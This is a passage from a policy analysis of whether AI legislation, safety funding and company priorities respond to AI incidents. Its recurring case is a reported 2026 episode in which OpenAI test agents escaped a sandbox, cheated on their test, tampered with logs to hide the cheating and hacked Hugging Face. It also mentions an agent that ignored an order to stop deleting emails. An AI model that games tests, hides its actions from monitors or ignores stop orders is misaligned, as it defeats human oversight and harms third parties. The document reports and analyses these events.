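These weaknesses do not make the incident counts a better guide to catastrophes. Suppose the experts are right that dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, and that the chance was just as high over the past decade. There would still have been a 62% chance of no such catastrophe in those ten years. Ten years without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 26% a year. The chance has also not been constant, because the systems that might cause a catastrophe in 2030 did not exist in 2016, so the lack of past catastrophes is even weaker evidence about future risk.

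Researchers can sometimes use small events to estimate the probability of larger ones that have not happened, as Clauset and Woodard did with terrorist attacks. But no single distribution covers the different kinds of harm in AI incidents. Recording ten thousand more invented court citations would not help estimate the probability of an AI-designed pandemic, because the two are different kinds of harm.

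Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more useful. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for this in AI. The database accepts near misses only if someone makes them public. In February 2026, for example, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta and carried on after being told to stop. The case is evidence that an agent can ignore an order to stop, but researchers would need controlled tests or a count of the times agents obeyed to learn how often this happens and whether it would also happen in more dangerous settings.

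## Do AI laws follow incidents?

In July 2026, a few months after one agent ignored an order to stop deleting emails, AI agents escaped human control on a much larger scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing about 10,000 agents on hacking tasks inside a *sandbox*, a sealed computing environment meant to have no internet access. Some of them found a way out, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, one of the largest platforms for sharing AI models. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require AI companies to maintain a "kill switch".

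The sponsors had a draft of their bill before OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill might not apply to the breach. The two-day gap between the disclosure and the bill is therefore weak evidence that the incident led to the legislation.

### The breach and the kill switch bill

Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that about 1,200 of the agents involved in the breach used a common message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). They worked out ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsored the bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives a simpler account in *AI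 is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). He writes that the model wanted the test's answer key, and that its lack of malice should scare people more, not less.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut a system down or cut off its users, and report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day.

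The covered incidents include cases where a system interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The list excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test.

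Lawyers could argue about that. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that the agents have left is hard to call controlled. But the bill does not define "structured testing." One of the models involved was also unreleased, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. This limit is also uncertain, because the condition is in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system.

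Even if the bill applied, a duty to keep a kill switch would not have made OpenAI use it. The company was running the agents itself and could presumably have stopped them. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing, had complained in a letter that OpenAI reportedly failed to take mitigation measures after discovering the incident.

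The bill is therefore nearly the opposite of a narrow fix, since it covers many possible failures but may miss the last one. Lieu's second argument for it does not depend on the breach. In June the Commerce Department learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The department used export controls to block foreigners from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu objects that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and argues that they should not have to devise procedures during an emergency.

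### Old drafts with a new argument

The bill's drafting stamp is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) places Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in in the same week, so the drafters could have known little about it when they finished this version. Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The sponsors argued for the kill switch bill as an answer to both the breach and the export-control episode in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

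Other members of Congress had proposals of their own.

| Bill | What it would require | What it covers | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Companies keep the ability to shut down large systems, and the government can order them to | Many kinds of lost control, outside testing | In a House committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Large developers publish risk reports and hire independent auditors | Risks of the most capable models | New outline on 19 November, without bill text |
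| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | A federal agency writes standards for finding, identifying and stopping agents | Agents on an organisation's own network | Introduced on 9 September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators face criminal and civil liability | Hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October |

The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to trace to an earlier proposal. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with provisions on risk reports and licensed auditors for large developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the new bill as one part of that draft.

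Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler unveiled the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September and introduced it six days later. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write its standards. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) notes that these would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would press federal contractors to meet them. The bill fits the breach loosely. OpenAI would have learned little from an inventory of agents, because it had launched these agents on purpose, but the planned standards on tamper-proof logs and real-time monitoring are relevant to what happened. The bill may also have had another name, since one supporter quoted in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) praises it as the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act".

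Even the interest in agents predated the breach. *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), a one-page summary from June, opens with the need for competition so that a few companies do not dominate the market for agents. By September, Sabin was listing Warner's bill among congressional attempts to make agents secure.

Kingdon's account of policy windows fits well here, because legislators had proposals ready when the breach gave them a problem to attach the proposals to.

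### A gap in the hacking law

The breach had more influence on the contents of Hawley's bill. Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit told Johnson that he would not use the law as it now stands for such a case. Another lawyer thought the defence of ignorance would weaken with each new incident, since a company that has seen its agents hack somebody can no longer say it did not know they could.

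The Hawley-Murphy bill would make liability depend less on intent and more on care. According to a news report from Taiwan, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. OpenAI was measuring the agents' ability to hack when they got out.

This is the narrowest of the four bills, and it would not cover an agent that gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. A year earlier, Hawley had proposed a wider bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over any harm they cause (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A general product-liability law would do more against the next unfamiliar failure, but it might leave the criminal law unchanged. Legislators learned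 a real lesson about criminal law from the breach, and a narrow amendment is a reasonable way to apply it.

Courts may settle part of the question before lawmakers do. On 29 September a non-profit group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### Why Congress has not acted

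In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that there was essentially no chance left of a federal law before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to President Trump's opposition to regulation. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding".

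At the hearing the next day, senators were still divided much as they had been before the breach. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee sided with the president and worried about falling behind China, while Democrats asked for mandatory standards. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let agents operate unchecked in its economy.

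Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better. Lieu would also reject a federal law that stopped states from going further. He still hopes to pass the kill switch bill before this Congress ends, and in January he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House. In October Trahan also proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

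Four months is too soon to conclude that the breach failed as a focusing event. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took more than a year to pass an oil spill law.

### Chatbots and deepfakes

Deaths linked to chatbots have led to new laws. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. The law covers *companion chatbots*, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, tell people who might be misled that they are talking to a machine, and every three hours remind users they know to be children to take a break. New York had enacted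 a similar law in May 2025, and Washington and Oregon followed in 2026.

Congress has moved in the same direction. The Washington Times (2025) reported that parents testified at a hearing in September 2025, and that a bipartisan group led by Hawley announced the GUARD Act the next month. Mollenkamp, covering the announcement for CQ Roll Call, described the senators as alarmed by stories of minors who died by suicide after using chatbots. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit children to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

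By the four tests, these laws look incident-led. They followed the deaths within about two years, their scope closely matches the harm in the news, and few legislators seem to have had plans for companion chatbots before. They also fit the expert ranking poorly, because the experts put overreliance on AI, including emotional dependence, near the bottom for severity. A crisis procedure may still be good value against a small risk, because it costs a company little, but nobody has yet measured how many deaths these procedures prevent.

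The US law on sexual deepfakes followed incidents in October 2023, when students at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. Elliston Berry, one of the Texas girls, and her mother took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Take It Down Act with Amy Klobuchar in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May. The act makes publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request.

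The act covers real photographs as well as fake ones. Nearly every state already had a law on real ones, and in 2022 Congress had given their victims a right to sue. So the deepfake incidents that the act's sponsors talked about helped to pass a broader national rule that also covers an older problem.

Fraud is the most common kind of deliberate harm on record, so if the number of recorded incidents drove legislation, a law against AI fraud would have come before either of these. Yet Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, a law firm's list of bills, shows the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the penalties for financial crimes committed with AI, as only introduced. The August edition, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), has the same entry, along with a bill against fraud by digital impersonation. Fraud is already illegal, which may make new penalties less urgent.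 Its victims are also scattered, and few have a story as terrible as Garcia's.

### Laws written before a disaster

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main counterexample to the idea that AI laws follow incidents. It includes duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies with the most powerful of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, and report serious incidents. No general-purpose model had caused a catastrophe when legislators wrote these rules.

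The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments had started adding some before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ChatGPT's success then made those rules one of the main disputes in the negotiations. The launch had hurt nobody, but it gave lawmakers a salient event to think about, and a demonstration of what a technology can do may change a law as much as an accident does.

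The rules now face their first large incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could from that month inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission did not need a new law to open the investigations, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the existing law's reach.

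California's legislators tried twice to prevent AI catastrophes. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down completely. The bill was aimed at disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether people were using a model in risky settings.

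Newsom then asked experts for advice, and a year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53. That law also focuses on the largest developers, so the objection about size cannot have been decisive. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers the law covers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

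The kill switch bill has the same shutdown duty and $100 million threshold for computing costs as California's SB 1047, and the same $500 million threshold and 15-day deadline as the state's SB 53. Whether or not Lieu's staff took these provisions from California, legislators had been working on the bill's main ideas for two years before the breach.

SB 53 also has a gap for testing, though a smaller one. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but not if the developer set up the test to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI set up its test to bring out hacking, so the agents' efforts to hide their cheating from OpenAI might still qualify. Even when writing forward-looking laws, legislators seem to have expected danger mainly from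 products in use rather than from testing. The breach gives them a good reason to correct these laws.

Wiener has so far responded to the breach by asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. He and legislators from New York and Illinois made the request on 4 September, calling the breach a "warning shot" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

### What gets proposed and what passes

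In most of these cases, the incident had little to do with the first draft, but it affected when the proposal got a hearing and what its supporters said about it. Two weeks after introducing the kill switch bill, Lieu cited new hacks as a reason to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The exceptions are the chatbot laws and the change to the hacking law, where incidents seem to have given legislators the idea.

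An incident is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass. SB 53 became law without a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face breach has not yet produced a federal law. The burden on companies appears to matter more. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. He had made a similar choice in signing SB 53 and vetoing SB 1047. He accepted procedures and disclosure but rejected stricter requirements both when bereaved parents were campaigning, as with the chatbot bills, and when there were no victims, as with SB 53 and SB 1047.

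Whether a law follows an incident also depends on who was hurt. Garcia and Berry could tell legislators what had happened to their families. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim was a company, and according to Lieu the agents were trying to get an answer key. Birkland found something similar with Three Mile Island, where the harm was also hard to see.

Half a dozen cases can't establish a rule, especially since legislative action made most of them well known. A fair test would begin with the incidents. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600, and very few have led to a law.

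### What 950 governance documents cover

AGORA is a collection of AI laws, bills and policies that belongs to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Staff from CSET and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate more than 950 of these documents on how well they cover the 24 types of risk in MIT's list. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, which is weak evidence that its ratings of the other 940 or so are reliable.

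In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current count, the five risks covered by the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five least covered are AI welfare and rights, risks from many agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, power centralization, and environmental harm.

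The result showing that documents often cover "governance failure" is unusable. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not identify this risk reliably enough to support that conclusion. The model may have mislabeled documents because every document in the collection is about governance. The current version adds a more general warning that the model tends to label a risk as covered when a document merely uses regulatory language. It also cautions that the collection is mostly American proposals, largely federal ones, and does not represent the world.

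Subject to those limits, none of the five risks that the experts ranked most severe is among the five that documents cover most. Security weaknesses are among the most covered, but that category is about attacks on AI systems, while the experts were worried about people using AI to attack others. Power centralization, one of the experts' top five, is among the least covered.

The risks covered in AI governance documents do not closely match those in the incident records. Lack of capability or robustness ranks high in both, but fraud, the second most common type of incident, is not among the five risks the documents cover most. The MIT researchers suggest that documents may tend to cover risks for which legal concepts already exist. Privacy, security and transparency all had laws long before modern AI, so some apparent neglect of new dangers may come from lawmakers' habit of using familiar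 concepts rather than from a reaction to recent headlines.

The breach exposed a risk that gets little coverage, the interaction of many agents. About 1,200 agents shared tips and files on a message board. The kill switch bill is broad, but it has no provision about agents working together.

A count like this cannot measure how much protection people have. A vetoed bill counts as much as a law in force, and a voluntary guideline would count as much as the whole EU AI Act. A document can mention a risk in its preamble without requiring anyone to address it, and a liability law that names no risks could reduce many of them. The MIT researchers let users filter the map for enacted documents, which removes the failed bills. Users would still need to know whom each law binds, what it requires them to do, how often officials enforce it, and how much harm that prevents.

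## Does AI safety funding follow incidents?

Donors can respond to an incident much faster than a legislature, and a governor can't veto their grants. After the Hugging Face breach, a few funders offered money for work on AI agents that escape their test environments. But these offers were small, and the much larger rise in AI safety funding had begun before the breach.

### Who pays and how they choose

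Manifund, a platform that passes donations on to AI safety projects, keeps a list of the main funders. The table uses figures from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Staff find most grants through their own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Staff choose, and nobody can apply |
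| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Staff recommend grants to wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Staff research, with few replies to proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Staff choose for a pool of donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Outside recommenders judge applications |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mostly open applications |

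The expected gifts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. This counts some money twice, because Coefficient also gives to smaller funders on the list. The total leaves out AI companies' own safety work and most government money. Some entries are close to guesses. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had still not published a list of its AI safety grants.

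Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the total. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff fund proposals submitted through public calls, renew grants to groups that have done well, and recruit founders for organisations they think the field lacks, according to the online post *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The post adds that each grantmaker Coefficient fails to hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The amount it gives each year therefore depends partly on hiring, regardless of what has been in the news.

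The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its funding decisions among more people. Twelve part-time recommenders advised on its main round in 2026, and about 40 other people each have $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between rounds. This system could respond to an incident within weeks.

Governments also fund AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of about £50 million a year and runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied in the first round, and 60 won grants. Reviewers judged each proposal's relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team. The institute says it worries that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable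 ones, which is a reason to fund research on failures that haven't happened yet.

### What two decades of grants show

In July 2026 a researcher published a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. It includes new organisations, papers, closures and 79 grants or public programmes worth $764 million. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

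More than half of the rise in governance grants came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and governance grants had already reached $10.3 million that year. The rise may also be less steep than it looks, because the published figures omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, about three times the recorded governance total for 2021.

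Donors' wealth affects funding more clearly than incidents do. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and within days the field lost one of its largest donors for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. The grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money.

The next change in donors' wealth could be much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of money to the planned share listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide nearly $40 billion annually across all causes. A twentieth of this annual amount would match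 everything AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. If the listings followed another large breach, anyone comparing dates would be tempted to credit the breach for the increase in funding.

The dataset's author also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is doubtful. The dataset contains about $339 million of government money, some of it in budgets that run for four or five years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that Coefficient alone committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. The dataset has about $28 million from Coefficient for 2024 because it counts only technical safety. It may well be missing government programmes too. Britain did set up its AI safety taskforce with £100 million in 2023, and several other countries later created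 institutes of their own. No AI disaster had happened, so this fits an explanation based on advancing capabilities better than one based on failures.

Money and research attention have not risen together, although they might be expected to if one wave of alarm drove the whole field. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has about 37 times as many papers as expected from the field's average ratio of papers to grant money. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the dataset's roughly $1 million of interpretability grants leaves out much of the work. AI companies do much of this research themselves, and a $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire is counted separately.

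The main problem with the dataset is that its author searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, so the number of events would have risen even if activity had not. It includes only 79 grants over two decades, while Coefficient made 232 in 2025 alone. It also records the field's activity but not AI failures, so it cannot show whether grants followed failures. Adding a list of incidents would not help much. AI capabilities, AI use, reported incidents and grants all grew over the same years, so almost any two of them would be correlated.

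### The reasons funders give

Coefficient gives two main reasons for the urgency of its AI grants in 2026. Its head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, citing faster progress, coding agents and AI companies' revenue. Coefficient also expects new donors, and wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the new money well. Coefficient's post mentions the Hugging Face breach only once, to praise a grantee that helped investigate it.

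Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organization took up AI safety about ten years ago because of "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Coefficient acted on this expected-harm argument long before most of the incidents now on record.

Coefficient Giving's public calls for proposals mostly justify funding by pointing to what the field lacks. *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders for new safety organisations, notes that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. An earlier call, issued under the funder's former name, Open Philanthropy, asked for better tests of what models can do and warned that independent testers had too little access to the models. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due in January 2026, asked for work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

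The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, described its programme in June 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He also warns that models could "break out and behave in unpredictable ways", a month before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done so. The Foundation therefore chose cybersecurity before the public knew of the breach. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reveals that one of the company's teams had already seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. There is no sign that this influenced the Foundation.

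The programme on young people looks more like a response to incidents. By June 2026, deaths linked to chatbots had been in the news for well over a year, and the experts had ranked overreliance on AI low for severity. Zaremba says that young people adopt AI early and that researchers know little about its effects on them, which is a good reason to fund research. He mentions no death or lawsuit, and the order of events is the only evidence that the deaths influenced the choice. The amount of money involved won't be known until the Foundation publishes its grants. OpenAI itself later pledged $2 million for research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

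Donors' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why they give, because donors would rather look far-sighted than reactive. A donor who has just read about the breach may also expect powerful AI sooner because of it, without saying so. Stated reasons are more convincing when the donor acted on them before the incident, as Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation both did.

### Money announced after the breach

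Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, made the most direct attempt to secure funding in response. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, that he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he called the attack unprecedented and said it deserved "an unprecedented response".

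Other support followed over the next three months. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered researchers free use of its model-training service. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, started a safety fund. So did the German investor Jan Beckers, through his GTR foundation. The chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power to British researchers, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a prize for inspections of AI companies.

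| Funder | Date in 2026 | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 24 August | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Safety of models that anyone can download |
| OpenAI | 3 September | $1 billion in discounted tools, training and support | Defending essential services from cyberattacks |
| GTR foundation | 14 September | €50 million over three to seven years | Many risks, including loss of control |
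| Mercor | 15 September | $5 million | Several topics, including escapes from sandboxes |
| Nvidia | 13 October | Computing worth $250 million over five years | Safety and security of AI agents |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By 1 November | $5 million to $20 million | Inspections between AI companies, to prevent leaks and escapes |

OpenAI's offer is the largest, but it is poorly matched to the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the offer would first help American water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks. OpenAI said it made the offer because attacks using AI would soon become far more common. Better defences at a water company would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their sandbox. Part of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company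 much less than the stated amount and could win it customers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) cites the company's recent release of two downloadable models as the reason for the grants. The GTR foundation had been making grants since 2023, and its new fund covers topics ranging from biological weapons to AI's gradual effects on human development.

The inspection prize and Mercor's fund are the closest match to the breach, because the descriptions of both mention sandbox escapes and both came after the most famous one so far. Together they are worth at most $25 million, or 1.4% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026. Even the prize may be an older idea with a new argument, like some of the bills in Congress. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, who would pay for at least half of the prize, also supports off-switches, speed limits and certification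 for data centres.

Funding can also match an incident's topic by coincidence. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of multi-agent systems, whose risks the breach exposed. Applications closed on 8 or 9 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so the funders had almost certainly planned the call before they knew of the breach. If they had opened it in September, it would have looked like a response. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, already included projects on detecting scheming agents and overseeing networks of agents.

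The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round gives a better test, because applications closed on 22 April, too early for anyone to have designed a project around the breach. The fund had expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million, but in September it recommended about $63 million. Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second donor, supplied $29 million of this, but Tallinn's $34 million alone exceeded the top of the range. The breach could have made the donors more generous towards these projects, but so could the projects' quality or the growth of AI, and the totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

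In August, the month after the breach, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. This is the most striking coincidence, but some of the growth was clearly already under way. Coefficient's commitments had doubled in 2025, and its staff had spent the spring finding ways to approve grants faster. In July it announced its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, which must have taken more than a few days to arrange.

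But Coefficient can now move quickly enough to respond to an incident. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also decided to give more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the breach. Redwood already had a $36 million grant from November 2025, so Coefficient valued its work well before July. The investigation may reasonably have strengthened the case for a larger grant, since it showed that Redwood's expertise was useful in a real emergency. Outsiders cannot check this further because Coefficient's public database omits several of its largest recent grants. The evidence shows only that the August total and the breach were close in time.

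### A few donors with the same fears

Donors who ignore the headlines can make the opposite mistake by spending too much on a catastrophe that they and their friends have imagined in detail. The six largest funders mostly name engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI as priorities. None names fraud, although it is the most common deliberate harm on record and Macroscopic's interest in misuse could include it.

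These choices are closer to the experts' ranking than to the incident counts. The agreement would be more reassuring if the experts and donors had formed their views independently. Some of the 272 experts probably work for organisations that these donors fund, and many people in both groups have read the same arguments for years.

There are also fewer independent donors than the list suggests. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money and nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. He and Tallinn both back Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders. In July the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation. If these people share a mistaken belief, separate funds will repeat the mistake, as in an availability cascade.

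The funders do differ in some ways. Macroscopic pays for work on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare, Astralis focuses on Asia and Europe, and GTR includes the concentration of power in its scope. Coefficient has one team that plans for powerful AI within a few years, while its other teams divide their funding across longer timelines. Coefficient also says that most of its work would be worth doing even if such AI took much longer to arrive.

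The source of the money could create a different bias. If the share listings succeed, many of the new donors will owe their fortunes to AI companies. They may be more willing to fund defences against hackers and pandemics than work on competition between AI companies or the concentration of power, two risks that the experts placed in their top five. As a precaution, Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that its policy grants do not affect its own wealth.

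Voters and customers cannot correct these donors' mistakes, and years without incidents are weak evidence about rare catastrophes, so incidents are one of the few outside checks the donors have. Berger told Smith that "exactly the stuff" his colleagues predicted years ago is now happening. That may be true of agents that break out of tests, but people remember predictions that came true more easily than ones that failed. A fairer check would need forecasts with probabilities that donors wrote down in advance, including those for incidents that never happened.

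## Do AI companies' safety priorities follow incidents?

Some AI companies write down in advance which disasters they want to prevent, though they usually don't give probabilities. OpenAI first published such a policy in December 2023, well before its models came close to the abilities it worried about. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, both *frontier AI companies* (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), have shown less foresight with products and internal tests. In four well-documented cases, one of the two added safeguards after a failure or a lawsuit, against a danger its own staff had already noticed.

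### Dangers named in advance

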